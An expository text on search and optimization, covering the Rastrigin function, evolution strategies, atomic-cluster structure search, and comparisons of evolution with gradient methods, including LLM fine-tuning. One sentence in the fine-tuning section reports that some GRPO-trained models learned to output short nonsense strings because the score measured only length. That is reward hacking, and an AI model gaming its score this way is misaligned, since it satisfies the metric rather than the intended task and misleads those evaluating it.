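Researchers usually state the problems in this section as costs, so here lower is better and gradient runs go downhill.

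### A bowl covered with ripples

The *Rastrigin function* is a standard test. With d coordinates, its formula is

f(x) = Σᵢ [xᵢ² + 10(1 − cos 2πxᵢ)].

The squares form a bowl with its lowest point at 0, and the cosines add ripples 20 units high and 1 unit apart. Each coordinate usually runs from −5.12 to 5.12, so along each one there is a local minimum near every whole number from −5 to 5. That makes 11ᵈ local minima, or about 26 billion for d = 10.

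The central basin covers about a tenth of the range in each of the d coordinates, so gradient descent with small steps from a random start reaches the best point with a probability of about 10⁻ᵈ. When d = 10, reaching it takes more than 10 billion runs on average.

Keeping the best of many runs hardly helps, because the function behaves like the problem with many independent parts. With 100 coordinates, a run ends at a function value of about 880 on average, and the best of 1,000 runs typically reaches about 620. The lowest possible value is 0.

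### Averaging out the ripples

Suppose we judge a point x by the average cost of many points scattered around it. In each coordinate, the scattered points follow a bell curve centred on x, with a standard deviation s called the *spread*.

- The average of the squared term is x² + s². The bowl rises by s² everywhere but keeps its shape.
- The average of the cosine is e^(−2π²s²) cos 2πx. The ripples shrink because some points land on crests and others in troughs.

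The averaged cost in each coordinate is therefore x² + s² + 10(1 − e^(−2π²s²) cos 2πx).

| Spread s | Ripples multiplied by | Ripple height | Local minima per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 9.1 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 3.4 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.14 | 1 |

At s = 0.5, the slope of the averaged cost is 2x + 0.45 sin 2πx. For positive x, the slope could be zero only where x is below 0.23, but the sine is positive there, so the slope is too. By symmetry, the only flat point is x = 0. Any spread s above about 0.44 also leaves only one flat point.

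### Why larger populations succeed more often

An evolution strategy evaluates each child once instead of calculating these averages, so each child's objective value includes the full ripple, which acts like noise. The noise cancels only when the strategy averages many surviving children to get its next starting point.

We can estimate how many it needs with d = 10, the spread held at 0.5, and the better half of the children surviving. In each generation, selection moves the survivors' average just under 2% of the way towards 0 in each coordinate, or about 4% once it is well inside the central basin. Chance also moves the average by about 0.5/√μ, where μ is the number of survivors. Selection moves the average more than chance does when it is far from 0 and less when it is close, so the average settles at a distance where the two effects balance.

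| Survivors | Typical distance from 0 in each coordinate | Chance that all ten coordinates are in the central basin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.21 | About 85% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | Nearly certain |

If the spread then shrinks, the search finishes at the bottom of whichever basin it is in.

Gradient descent can also smooth the ripples by averaging the slopes at scattered points, but it too needs many points. At x = 2 with a spread of 0.5, the average slope is 4, and individual slopes vary around it with a standard deviation of about 44, so estimating the average with a standard error of 1 takes about 2,000 slopes. The population's advantage therefore comes from sampling widely.

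### How the spread adapts

A real search has to start with a wide spread and finish with a narrow one. Omeradzic and Beyer (2024), in *On the Interaction of Adaptive Population Control with Cumulative Step-Size Adaptation*, study a common way to do this:

1. Scatter the children around the current point, with the same spread in every coordinate.
2. Average the better half to get the next point.
3. Add this step to a running record of recent steps, in which older steps count less. Measure steps in units of the spread, scaled so that the size of the population doesn't matter.
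4. Compare the length of the record with the length it would have if selection were random, which is about √d.
5. Widen the spread if the record is longer than that, and narrow it if the record is shorter.

Fernando and De Silva (2025) explain in *Improving population size adapting CMA-ES algorithm on step-size blow-up* that the record of past steps is long when the steps point in the same direction and short when they cancel out. With d = 100, its expected length is about 10. In one version that Omeradzic and Beyer tested, a length of 12 widens the spread by 2% in one generation, and a length of 8 narrows it by the same percentage.

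On the Rastrigin function, the spread is wide at first, so the search follows the bowl. The steps start to cancel out near the centre, and the spread narrows. Once the spread falls below about 0.44, the ripples affect the search again, and it succeeds if it is already in the central basin.

A second advantage of larger populations is that they keep a wider spread at the same distance from the bottom. On a smooth bowl with 100 coordinates, Omeradzic and Beyer measured a spread of about 0.41 times the distance for 100 survivors. In their formula, the spread grows with the square root of the number of survivors, so 1,000 survivors would give about 1.3 times the distance. The spread therefore falls below 0.44 at 1.1 units from the bottom with 100 survivors, but only at 0.3 units with 1,000.

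### Success rates and costs

Omeradzic and Beyer ran this method on Rastrigin functions with 2,048 children and 1,024 survivors per generation. They started every run outside the rippled region and counted it as successful if the function value fell below 0.001. They replaced the 10 in the formula with a ripple strength A and chose A for each number of coordinates so that about 90% of runs would succeed.

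| Coordinates | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple strength A | 65 | 33 | 12 | 7 | 3 |

The case with 100 coordinates is close to the standard function. The formula for a smooth bowl gives about 600 generations for a run of this length, or 1.2 million evaluations, and the ripples probably add to this. Restarted gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ runs.

CMA-ES, which also adapts the shape of its bell curve, has a much smaller default population of 4 + 3 ln d children, rounded down. That is 10 for d = 10 and 17 for d = 100. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) describes a related method that found the Rastrigin optimum reliably with a population of 100 but not with 20.

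Since the right population size is hard to guess, some methods change it during the run. Omeradzic and Beyer compared three rules that increase the population when progress stalls and reduce it when progress resumes. Two of them, APOP and pcCSA, mostly used fewer evaluations than a constant 1,024 survivors. APOP gave the best results overall, but when d was large, the third rule, PSA, did best and pcCSA succeeded much less often. Fernando and De Silva describe an existing method that, on the two-coordinate Rastrigin function, widened the spread each time it adjusted the population and stopped improving after 10 to 15 generations.

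Growing the population can't rescue a search whose spread is already shrinking exponentially in a local optimum, which is the case covered by the main proof in *Population Control meets Doob's Martingale Theorems* (Cauwet and Teytaud, 2020). Suppose the spread halves in each generation while the population doubles. After 20 generations, there are a million times as many children, but the spread is a million times narrower. The farthest of a million children is typically only about five times the spread from the center, so none of them escapes the local optimum. On a plateau, the spread doesn't shrink to zero, and Cauwet and Teytaud proved that a growing population eventually leaves it.

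Anne Auger and Nikolaus Hansen's 2005 method avoids the problem by restarting CMA-ES with a new wide spread and twice the population each time. Suppose the first run has 10 children per generation and the search needs 640 to succeed. The seven runs then have 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 children per generation. Omeradzic and Beyer found that once the population is large, its size hardly affects the number of generations needed on a smooth bowl. If all seven runs take the same number of generations, the six failed runs together use slightly fewer evaluations than the successful one, so the whole search uses about twice as many as it would if the user had known the right size from the start.

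### Searching one coordinate at a time

The Rastrigin function is easier to optimize than it appears from these figures, because it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one coordinate. *Average Convergence Rate of Evolutionary Algorithms II* (2018), for example, writes the two-coordinate function as the sum of two one-coordinate functions. We can therefore fix all the coordinates but one, try 103 values of that coordinate at intervals of 0.1, keep the best, and move on to the next. With 100 coordinates this takes 10,300 evaluations and ends in the central basin, where a single gradient run can finish the search. The evolution strategy needs about a hundred times as many evaluations.

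This shortcut depends on the ripples lining up with the coordinates. If we rotate the function so that they don't, a search that changes one coordinate at a time generally gets stuck. The evolution strategy scatters its children equally in all directions, so rotation doesn't affect it. Success on the unrotated function is still weak evidence for evolutionary search, since anyone who suspected that the coordinates were independent would use the coordinate-by-coordinate search, which takes less computation.

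### When the overall shape misleads

Averaging works because of the bowl under the ripples. If the depths of the local minima were unrelated to their positions, averaging would leave a nearly flat surface, and a population would gain as little information as it did on the randomly placed peaks.

Averaging can also lead a population to the wrong region. Suppose a landscape has two funnels, and the one with the lower minimum is half as wide in every coordinate. With ten coordinates, the wide funnel has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the volume, so a first population of 1,000 random points has about one member in the better funnel. That member could have a poor objective value if it landed near the rim. A larger population doesn't solve this, because it follows the overall trend more closely, and that trend mostly leads into the wide funnel. Independent restarts with small populations have some chance of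 starting in the narrow one.

In 2006, Monte Lunacek and Darrell Whitley proposed testing a landscape's overall structure by its *dispersion*, which is how far apart the best few of many random points are. If these points get closer together as the sample grows, the landscape probably has one main funnel. If they stay far apart, good solutions lie in separate regions, and CMA-ES tends to do poorly.

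### Gradient descent with a population of atomic clusters

Physicists face a similar landscape when they look for the lowest-energy arrangement of a group of atoms. The number of local minima grows exponentially with the number of atoms. To *relax* an arrangement, a program moves the atoms downhill along the energy's gradient until the energy reaches a local minimum.

In 1995, Deaven and Ho, in *Molecular geometry optimization with a genetic algorithm*, combined relaxation with a population:

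1. Relax a few random clusters, typically four.
2. Choose two parents, favouring low energies.
3. Cut both parents through their centres with a randomly angled plane, and join the top of one to the bottom of the other. Shift the cut if the child has the wrong number of atoms.
4. Relax the child.
5. Let it replace a member with a higher energy, unless the population already contains a cluster with almost the same energy.

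The method found the football-shaped molecule C₆₀ from random atomic positions after about 5,000 matings. At about 16 gradient steps per child, this took at least 80,000 gradient evaluations.

Smaller carbon clusters were sometimes harder. For C₂₀, nearly all runs without mutation got stuck on simple rings, but about a quarter found the best structure when 5% of the children were also mutated. For C₃₀, the success rate within 4,000 matings was 80% without mutation and nearly 100% with it. Mating also helped, since the search was drastically less efficient with mutation alone.

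Deaven and Ho compared their method with simulated annealing, which had never found C₆₀ from random positions. That comparison doesn't show whether the population would have beaten restarted gradient descent.

Oganov, Ma and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary crystal structure prediction and novel high-pressure phases*, compared evolutionary search with random restarts for finding the best repeating block of atoms in a crystal. Both methods relax every candidate, but their evolutionary program, USPEX, also makes new candidates by joining slabs of two parents. For gallium arsenide with 8 atoms per block, about 0.2% of relaxed random structures were the best one, so random restarts need about 500 relaxations on average. USPEX found it within 30. For a magnesium silicate with 40 atoms per block, none of 120,000 random starts found the best structure, while USPEX needed 600 to 950 relaxations.

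They give two main reasons for the difference. Atoms interact mostly with their near neighbours, so a slab cut from a good structure is still good when joined to another slab. The lowest-energy structures also tend to lie close together, in one funnel or a few. For gallium arsenide, they found that lower-energy structures were more similar to the best one.

### The 38-atom cluster

The usual test problem for these methods is a cluster of atoms that interact according to the *Lennard-Jones* model, a simple model in which two atoms attract each other at a distance and repel each other when too close. With 55 atoms, the landscape has a single funnel, leading to a structure with the symmetry of an icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces.

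The energy landscape of a cluster of 38 Lennard-Jones atoms has two funnels. According to Doye, Miller and Wales in *The double-funnel energy landscape of the 38-atom Lennard-Jones cluster*, the lowest-energy structure is a truncated octahedron with an energy of −173.93. The second lowest, an incomplete icosahedron with an energy of −173.25, is at the bottom of the other funnel. In a sample of 6,000 minima, 446 belonged to the icosahedral funnel and only 47 to the octahedral one. To move between the funnels, a cluster has to pass through disordered structures with much higher energies. Disordered clusters resemble icosahedral ones more closely than octahedral ones, so a relaxing cluster nearly always enters the icosahedral funnel. Researchers first found the lowest-energy structure by physical reasoning, without a search.

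The table shows the average number of relaxations each method needed to find the best structure. The figures for random starts come from Pickard (2019), *Hyperspatial optimisation of structures*, and those for the other two methods come from Schönborn, Goedecker and colleagues (2008), *The performance of Minima Hopping and Evolutionary Algorithms for cluster structure prediction*. *Minima hopping* keeps a single cluster. It sets the atoms moving until the cluster escapes from a local minimum, then relaxes it again. If the cluster returns to a minimum it has already visited, the method moves the atoms harder.

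| Atoms | Random starts, loosely packed | Random starts, densely packed | Population | Minima hopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1,000,000 | 7,900 | 1,265 | 1,190 |
| 55 | 400,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 190 |

The population beats the best random starts by a factor of 40 on the single funnel, but only by about 6 on the double funnel. These factors are approximate because the two studies used different relaxation methods. The packing of the starting clusters has a larger effect, changing the computation that restarts need by a factor of about 100. Better random starts might therefore close some of the gap Oganov and colleagues found for crystals.

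Pickard also improved the restarts without adding a population. Each relaxation begins in four dimensions, where atoms can move around one another, and a growing penalty pushes them back into three. This reduced the number of starts to about 1,600 to 2,500 for 38 atoms, close to the population's figure, but it still took at least 1,600 for 55 atoms. In *Improving structure search with hyperspatial optimization and TETRIS seeding*, Gochitashvili, Meyers and colleagues (2025) confirmed the improvement for Lennard-Jones clusters but found little or no advantage for gold clusters with a more realistic energy model.

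A search that keeps one solution can rival a population, as on the travelling salesman problem. Minima hopping, which keeps a single cluster, does about as well as a population on 38 atoms. Versions of one method can differ more than the two approaches do. *Minima hopping* describes an earlier test in which the same kind of single-cluster search, using random displacements as its moves, visited about 34,000 minima before it found the 38-atom optimum.

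Another disadvantage of the population was that its performance depended on tuning its settings for each cluster. When Schönborn and colleagues used standard settings instead, its performance fell by up to half, whereas minima hopping used the same settings throughout. On 38 atoms, the population did best when no members survived from one generation to the next, which probably made it easier to leave the wrong funnel.

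With 75 atoms, the best structure is again in a narrow funnel. Minima hopping needed about 27,000 relaxations to find it, and the evolutionary algorithm did not find it in 100,000. It succeeded with 74 and 100 atoms, where the best structures are icosahedral, but failed with 98 atoms, where the best structure is not. Schönborn and colleagues attribute such failures to one type of structure taking over the population, and they cite earlier work that solved the problem with *niches*, which limit how many members can share the same type.

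## Does evolution ever beat gradient descent at training neural networks?

Evolution has matched or beaten gradient methods on some training tasks, nearly all of them ones where the gradient method has only a noisy estimate of the slope. In a neural network, a candidate is a list of *parameters*, the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. Large language models have billions of them.

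### Two kinds of gradient

In *supervised training*, every example comes with the right answer, and a *loss* measures how far the network's output is from it. The loss is a known formula, so reverse-mode differentiation gives its exact gradient on any batch of examples. An evolution strategy has to estimate the same gradient from scores, which takes more evaluations as the number of parameters grows.

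In *reinforcement learning*, a network chooses a series of actions and gets a score for the result, as when it plays a video game. There is usually no usable formula linking the parameters to the score, because the score also depends on how the game responds to each action. *Policy-gradient* methods make the network choose its actions partly at random, then adjust the parameters so that the actions in high-scoring games become more likely. On average, these adjustments move the parameters in a direction that raises the score, but a good score after 1,000 actions gives little information about which actions produced it.

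*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) compares the noise in gradient estimates from policy-gradient methods and evolution strategies. If each action has little effect on the final score, the variance of the simplest policy-gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions. If games become ten times longer, the method has to average about ten times as many of them for the same accuracy. An evolution strategy adds noise to the parameters once, before the game starts, so the length of the game doesn't affect the variance of its estimate.

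Policy-gradient methods can reduce this noise by ignoring an action's distant effects or by training a second network to predict scores, but both can bias the gradient estimate.

Extra parameters don't always slow an evolution strategy. Shir showed this for directions that don't affect the score. Salimans and colleagues give another example, a model that receives every input twice and has a separate parameter for each copy. The model has twice as many parameters, but the search is no harder if we halve the noise and the step size.

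### Evolution against exact gradients

When an exact gradient is available, evolution needs far more computation to match gradient descent. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) describes a 2017 experiment on an image network with about three million parameters, where an evolution strategy came close to stochastic gradient descent once its population was large enough. Populations in that line of work were 10,000 or more. Computing a gradient takes roughly as much computation as three evaluations, so on the same batch of data, one update with a population of 10,000 takes as much computation as about 3,000 gradient steps.

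*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where evolution reached a lower loss than gradient descent. The task was to train a small language model to predict the next character of a text, with evolution using populations of up to 1,048,576. Evolution's best test loss was 3.40 bits per character, compared with 3.58 for a model of the same depth and width trained by gradient descent. Both methods used 16 sequences of text per step, but the run with the largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as gradient descent.

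The models also had different designs, and the gradient run used plain stochastic gradient descent rather than the adaptive versions used in most language-model training. The experiment therefore suggests that evolution can get more out of a fixed amount of data when computation is plentiful, but not that it trains models faster.

Evolution has a clearer advantage when the network itself has no useful gradient. Sarkar and colleagues' model stores its parameters as 8-bit whole numbers, so its loss changes in jumps. Training such a model with backpropagation requires special workarounds, while an evolution strategy only has to run it.

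### Games and walking robots in 2017

Salimans and colleagues tested an evolution strategy on 51 Atari games. Training on a billion frames of each game took about an hour on 720 processor cores. The evolution strategy scored higher than A3C, a policy-gradient method trained for a day, on 23 games and lower on 28. The two methods used about the same amount of computation, although the evolution strategy played about three times as many frames.

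The evolution strategy's main advantage was in elapsed time. It took 11 hours to teach a simulated humanoid to walk on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 80 such machines. Gradient methods have to send whole gradients between machines, but here each machine knew the others' random seeds, so it had to send only one number, its score. On six simpler control tasks, the evolution strategy needed 0.3 to 7.9 times as much simulated experience as a policy-gradient method to reach the same score.

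*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a method further removed from gradients. It trained networks of more than four million parameters using a genetic algorithm with a population of about 1,000, truncation selection, mutation and no crossover. The table shows scores on six of the paper's 13 games. DQN is a gradient method that learns to predict the value of each action.

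| Game | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Evolution strategy | A3C | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 1,164 | 4,536 | 370 | 191 | 797 |
| Venture | 488 | 969 | 760 | 23 | 163 |
| Kangaroo | 1,099 | 3,790 | 11,200 | 94 | 7,259 |
| Asterix | 1,197 | 1,850 | 1,440 | 22,140 | 4,359 |
| Seaquest | 503 | 798 | 1,390 | 2,355 | 5,861 |
| Enduro | 36 | 60 | 95 | −82 | 729 |

A3C had the best score on four of the 13 games, and each of the other methods except random search had the best score on three. The genetic algorithm took about four hours on one desktop computer, compared with seven to ten days for DQN. Such and colleagues estimated that it used a fifth of DQN's computation, although it played five times as many frames.

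Random search, which only samples random networks and keeps the best, beat DQN on three games, the evolution strategy on three and A3C on six. So some of these games may be easy, with many good networks close to the usual starting points, and the gradient methods of the time may have done badly on them. On the humanoid walking task, where random search is unlikely to work, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy to reach a slightly worse result.

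Such and colleagues also built a maze in which a robot's score rises as its straight-line distance to the exit shrinks, which leads it into dead ends. The standard genetic algorithm, the evolution strategy and two gradient methods all got stuck. A genetic algorithm that ignored the score and selected robots that ended up in new places found the exit. Both genetic algorithms used a population, so their different results in this maze came from what they selected for.

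Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter found in *Back to Basics* that a simpler evolution strategy than OpenAI's did as well or better on Atari. These results didn't displace gradient methods. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which learns by gradient descent, became the first program to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. Researchers used evolution strategies on networks of a few million parameters at most until they tried them on language models.

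### Fine-tuning language models

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model answers a question, a checker scores the answer, and that one score applies to hundreds or thousands of *tokens*, the word fragments the model produces one at a time. Policy gradients are noisy in long episodes like these. The standard method, *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of answers to each question and makes the tokens of the better-than-average answers more likely.

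Qiu and colleagues applied an evolution strategy to all the parameters of models with 0.5 to 8 billion of them. Each update goes as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a small random number to every parameter of each copy.
2. Let each copy answer the training questions, always choosing its most likely next token.
3. Score the copies, then rescale the scores so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
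4. Average the 30 sets of random numbers, weighted by the rescaled scores, and move the original model a small step in that direction.

They tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which you combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Each method generated the same number of answers in training. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, simple version | Best reinforcement-learning result | Evolution strategy |
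|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 13.9 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 30.9 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 54.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 49.9 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy beat the baselines on every model, using the same settings throughout. But its lead depended partly on the reinforcement-learning software. On the smallest model, a better implementation raised GRPO from 0.3% to 13%, which left the evolution strategy only about one percentage point ahead of the best baseline.

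On standard maths benchmarks, the evolution strategy was competitive with, but did not beat, models from teams that had carefully tuned their reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues also used it to raise a model's Sudoku score from 2.5% to 69.5%, but gave no reinforcement-learning result for comparison.

The evolution strategy was more consistent than GRPO. When the goal was to give shorter answers, GRPO's scores varied about 15 times as much from run to run. Some GRPO runs learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, which earned a high score because the score measured only length. None of the evolution runs did this.

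### Replications and objections

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, repeated the comparison on a 4-billion-parameter model. After 300 updates, the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. After 100 updates, it scored higher than GRPO on three tasks but lower on chemistry questions (68.1% versus 74.9%).

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, matched the methods by total computation instead. Evolution skips backpropagation, so it could use 32 copies of the model for every 8 answers GRPO sampled. GRPO gained more on average when the model had one try at each question, but the evolution strategy did better when the model had 16 or 32 tries and needed only one correct answer.

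A model trained with GRPO can do well with one try and badly with many, because GRPO concentrates on answers that already work. Suppose a test has two questions. One model solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second. Another solves them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2. With one try, the first model averages 45% and the second 30%. With 32 tries, the first reaches 50% and the second nearly 100%. In 15 of 18 comparisons in Ba and colleagues' easier setting, the model did worse at both 16 and 32 tries after GRPO training than before it.

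The best evidence on how the evolution strategy works is how far the parameters move. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, the evolution strategy moved the model about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did. They explain most of this distance as a random walk. If only chance moved the parameters, the squared distance would be α²dT/N, where α is the step size, d the number of parameters, T the number of updates and N the population. With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion and N = 30, the formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00.

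Nearly all the movement is therefore sideways, as on the round hill in 1,000 dimensions, but most sideways directions hardly affect the score. This would explain how a population of 30 can be enough for a model with billions of parameters. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning depends on only a few directions.

Hoy and colleagues also mixed the parameters of the two trained models in different proportions. The mixtures scored about as well as the originals, so both methods seem to have climbed the same hill. The evolution strategy's lead therefore more likely comes from a less noisy estimate of the uphill direction than from its population finding a better peak. This fits the earlier point that small mutations follow the gradient on average. Sarkar and colleagues prove that this still holds as the number of parameters grows, if the noise shrinks fast enough.

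Changing the parameters so much might damage a model's other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) raises this objection, based on tests with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Its ability to follow instructions improved with evolution and declined with GRPO. Ba and colleagues found that a small share of larger parameter changes produced the gains, and that other abilities mostly survived with suitable settings. They blame the earlier losses on overfitting to small training sets. Hoy and colleagues used only 200 training examples per task, so their result doesn't settle whether large parameter changes caused the losses.

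### Larger populations

An ordinary evolution strategy is slow on a GPU because every copy of the network needs its own full set of parameters. Sarkar and colleagues' EGGROLL builds each random change to a table of parameters by multiplying a column of random numbers by a row of random numbers. A 4,096 by 4,096 table then takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The GPU can do the shared part of the calculation once and add a small correction for each copy.

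On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, and GRPO only 64. The model was an RWKV, a recurrent design that needs little memory per answer. On the more common Transformer design, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO, so part of its lead on RWKV probably comes from fitting more answers on a GPU.

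Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that changes this simple add only 0.098% to the sampling variance for a table 4,096 wide. Their version evaluates each random direction once instead of twice. Given the same amount of time, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and never significantly worse.

The right population size also depends on the kind of score. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han studied why some researchers succeed with a single random direction per update while others need about 30. Suppose two perturbed copies of a model each answer one question correctly 90% of the time, independently. If the score is only right or wrong, they tie 82% of the time, and a tie gives no information about which copy is better. A smooth score, such as the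 probability the model gives to the right answer, almost never ties. Ba and colleagues found that larger models need smaller populations.

Evolution can also handle scores that are awkward for gradient methods. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training a model to judge its own knowledge. The score depends on how the model's answer to a question relates to its separate report on whether it knows the answer. Standard gradient training works on one example at a time, while an evolution strategy needs only the combined score.

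### Why many runs gain little in supervised training

When the exact gradient is available, evolving a population would be worth the computation only if it found better minima. But in large networks, most of the minima that gradient descent finds have similar losses.

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2015), Anna Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks from random starting points at each of several sizes, on small images of handwritten digits. Small networks sometimes ended with a much worse loss than others of the same size. The final losses varied less among larger networks.

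This makes restarts inefficient. If the final losses have a standard deviation of 1% of their average, the best of 1,000 runs typically has a loss only about 3% below average, and finding it takes 1,000 times the computation of a single run.

One reason for the similarity is that many minima are copies of one another. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so a layer of 500 units has about 10¹¹³⁴ equivalent orderings. This symmetry also makes recombination harder. Suppose two networks each have one unit that detects horizontal lines and one that detects vertical lines, but in opposite orders. A child that takes its first unit from one parent and its second from the other has two detectors of one kind and none of the other.

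Another reason is that a point with zero slope is a local minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If each of 1,000 directions curved up or down at random, this would happen once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases. The curvatures in a real network aren't independent, but in 2014 Razvan Pascanu and colleagues argued that most flat points with a high loss are *saddles*, where the loss still curves downwards in some direction. Timur Garipov and colleagues (2018) later found that a simple curve of nearly constant low loss can connect two separately trained networks, even when the loss is high on the straight line between them.

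Choromanska and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on assumptions that don't hold for real networks, and the experiments cover only minima that gradient descent reaches from the usual starting points. In reinforcement learning, a misleading score can still create bad local optima, as in the maze.

Networks with the same loss can also behave differently on new kinds of data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on one type of trick question, which swaps a sentence's subject and object. Training several copies can therefore be worth the computation if a second test is available to choose between them.

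### Selecting among gradient runs

A hybrid can use gradients to change the parameters and selection to choose between runs. The best known is *population-based training*, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017:

1. Start several dozen gradient runs with different settings, such as the step size.
2. Compare their scores at regular intervals.
3. Replace each run in the bottom fifth with a copy of one from the top fifth, including its parameters and settings.
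4. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and continue training.

On a set of three-dimensional navigation games, the method averaged 106% of human performance, while the same number of independent runs with random settings averaged 93%. Unlike independent runs with fixed settings, it can change settings during training, for example by starting with large steps and shrinking them later.

Selection can favor early progress over the best final result. Suppose a run with small steps has a loss of 0.4 at the first comparison and would eventually reach 0.2, while a run with large steps has a loss of 0.5 and would eventually reach 0.1. Selection may discard the run with large steps, even though its final loss would have been lower.

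Ke Xue and colleagues (2021) address a different weakness in *Evolutionary Gradient Descent for Non-convex Optimization*, which is that gradient descent can get stuck at saddle points. Their method runs gradient descent on a population and uses mutation to escape them. For example, the function x² − y² has no slope at (0, 0), so gradient descent stays there. If a mutation moves y to 0.001, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 then multiplies y by 1.2 at each step, and y passes 1 after 38 steps. They proved that the method escapes such points, with a better guarantee on speed than earlier algorithms, and it did well on artificial functions and reinforcement-learning tasks. The proof doesn't show that the population reaches the global minimum.

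*Warm restarts*, which Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter proposed in 2016, need only one run. The step size repeatedly shrinks almost to zero and jumps back to its original value, while the parameters continue from where they were. The large steps act like the kick in iterated local search, except that the run always continues from the newest point. On image classification, Loshchilov and Hutter typically needed a quarter to half as many passes through the data as with the usual schedules to get comparable or better results. Combining the predictions of the networks saved at the end of each cycle often works better than using any one of them.

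Warm restarts therefore suit problems where a good starting step size is already known, since they add no computation to a single run. Population-based training with 40 runs takes about 40 times as much computation, so it makes more sense when the settings are unknown and finding them would take dozens of trial runs anyway.

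## How many evaluations does a piece of knowledge save?

Someone who knows a good step size can train a network in one run instead of dozens. Any other fact about a problem also saves evaluations if the search method uses it, and a short calculation shows how many.

### The exchange rate

If a method draws candidates independently, and each draw is the solution with probability p, it needs 1/p draws on average, as with restarts. For 64-bit strings and no prior knowledge, p is 1/2⁶⁴, so the search takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ draws on average. Learning the first bit doubles p and halves the expected number of draws. Each further bit halves it again, so b correct bits shorten the search by a factor of 2ᵇ.

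The value of any fact in bits, whether or not it is about a single digit, is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it raises p. For example, about a tenth of all 64-digit strings have as many 1s as 0s, so knowing that the best string is one of them shortens the search only by a factor of ten and is worth 3.3 bits.

Each bit of knowledge halves the number of evaluations remaining, so earlier bits save more. In a search that would take 2⁶⁴ evaluations, the first bit saves about 9 × 10¹⁸ and the last saves one.

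Bits of knowledge add up only if they all raise the chance of the same hit. If better moves double the chance of an improvement at each of ten steps of a climb, the climb takes half as many evaluations, not a thousandth as many, because the total is the sum of the evaluations for each step.

### Candidates that take different times to test

Some candidates take longer to test than others. Solomonoff (1986), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this to a gambling house where every bet has the same prize but a different price. If bet i wins with probability pᵢ and costs tᵢ, placing the bets in order of pᵢ/tᵢ, highest first, minimizes average spending. Suppose one candidate works with probability 0.5 and takes 100 seconds to test, and another works with probability 0.2 and takes 10 seconds. Testing the quick one first takes 10 + 0.8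 × 100 = 90 seconds on average, and testing the likely one first takes 105 seconds.

Usually nobody knows the times in advance. In 1973 Leonid Levin solved this problem for searches over computer programs by running all the programs side by side. Each program gets a share of the computer's time equal to its probability P, so a program that needs time T on its own finishes after T/P. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives a program of ℓ bits the share 2^(−ℓ), so the search takes at most 2^ℓ × T. The method must also check every program's output, so it works only if checking is fast.

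Solomonoff's version tests the candidates one after another. It sets a time limit, gives each candidate a share in proportion to its probability, and doubles the limit if nothing works. Solomonoff puts the total time below 2t/p, where t is the time needed to test the successful candidate and p is its probability, but the total can approach 4t/p if the last limit is nearly twice t/p. When the probabilities reflect everything we know, the search takes at most a small multiple of the shortest possible time.

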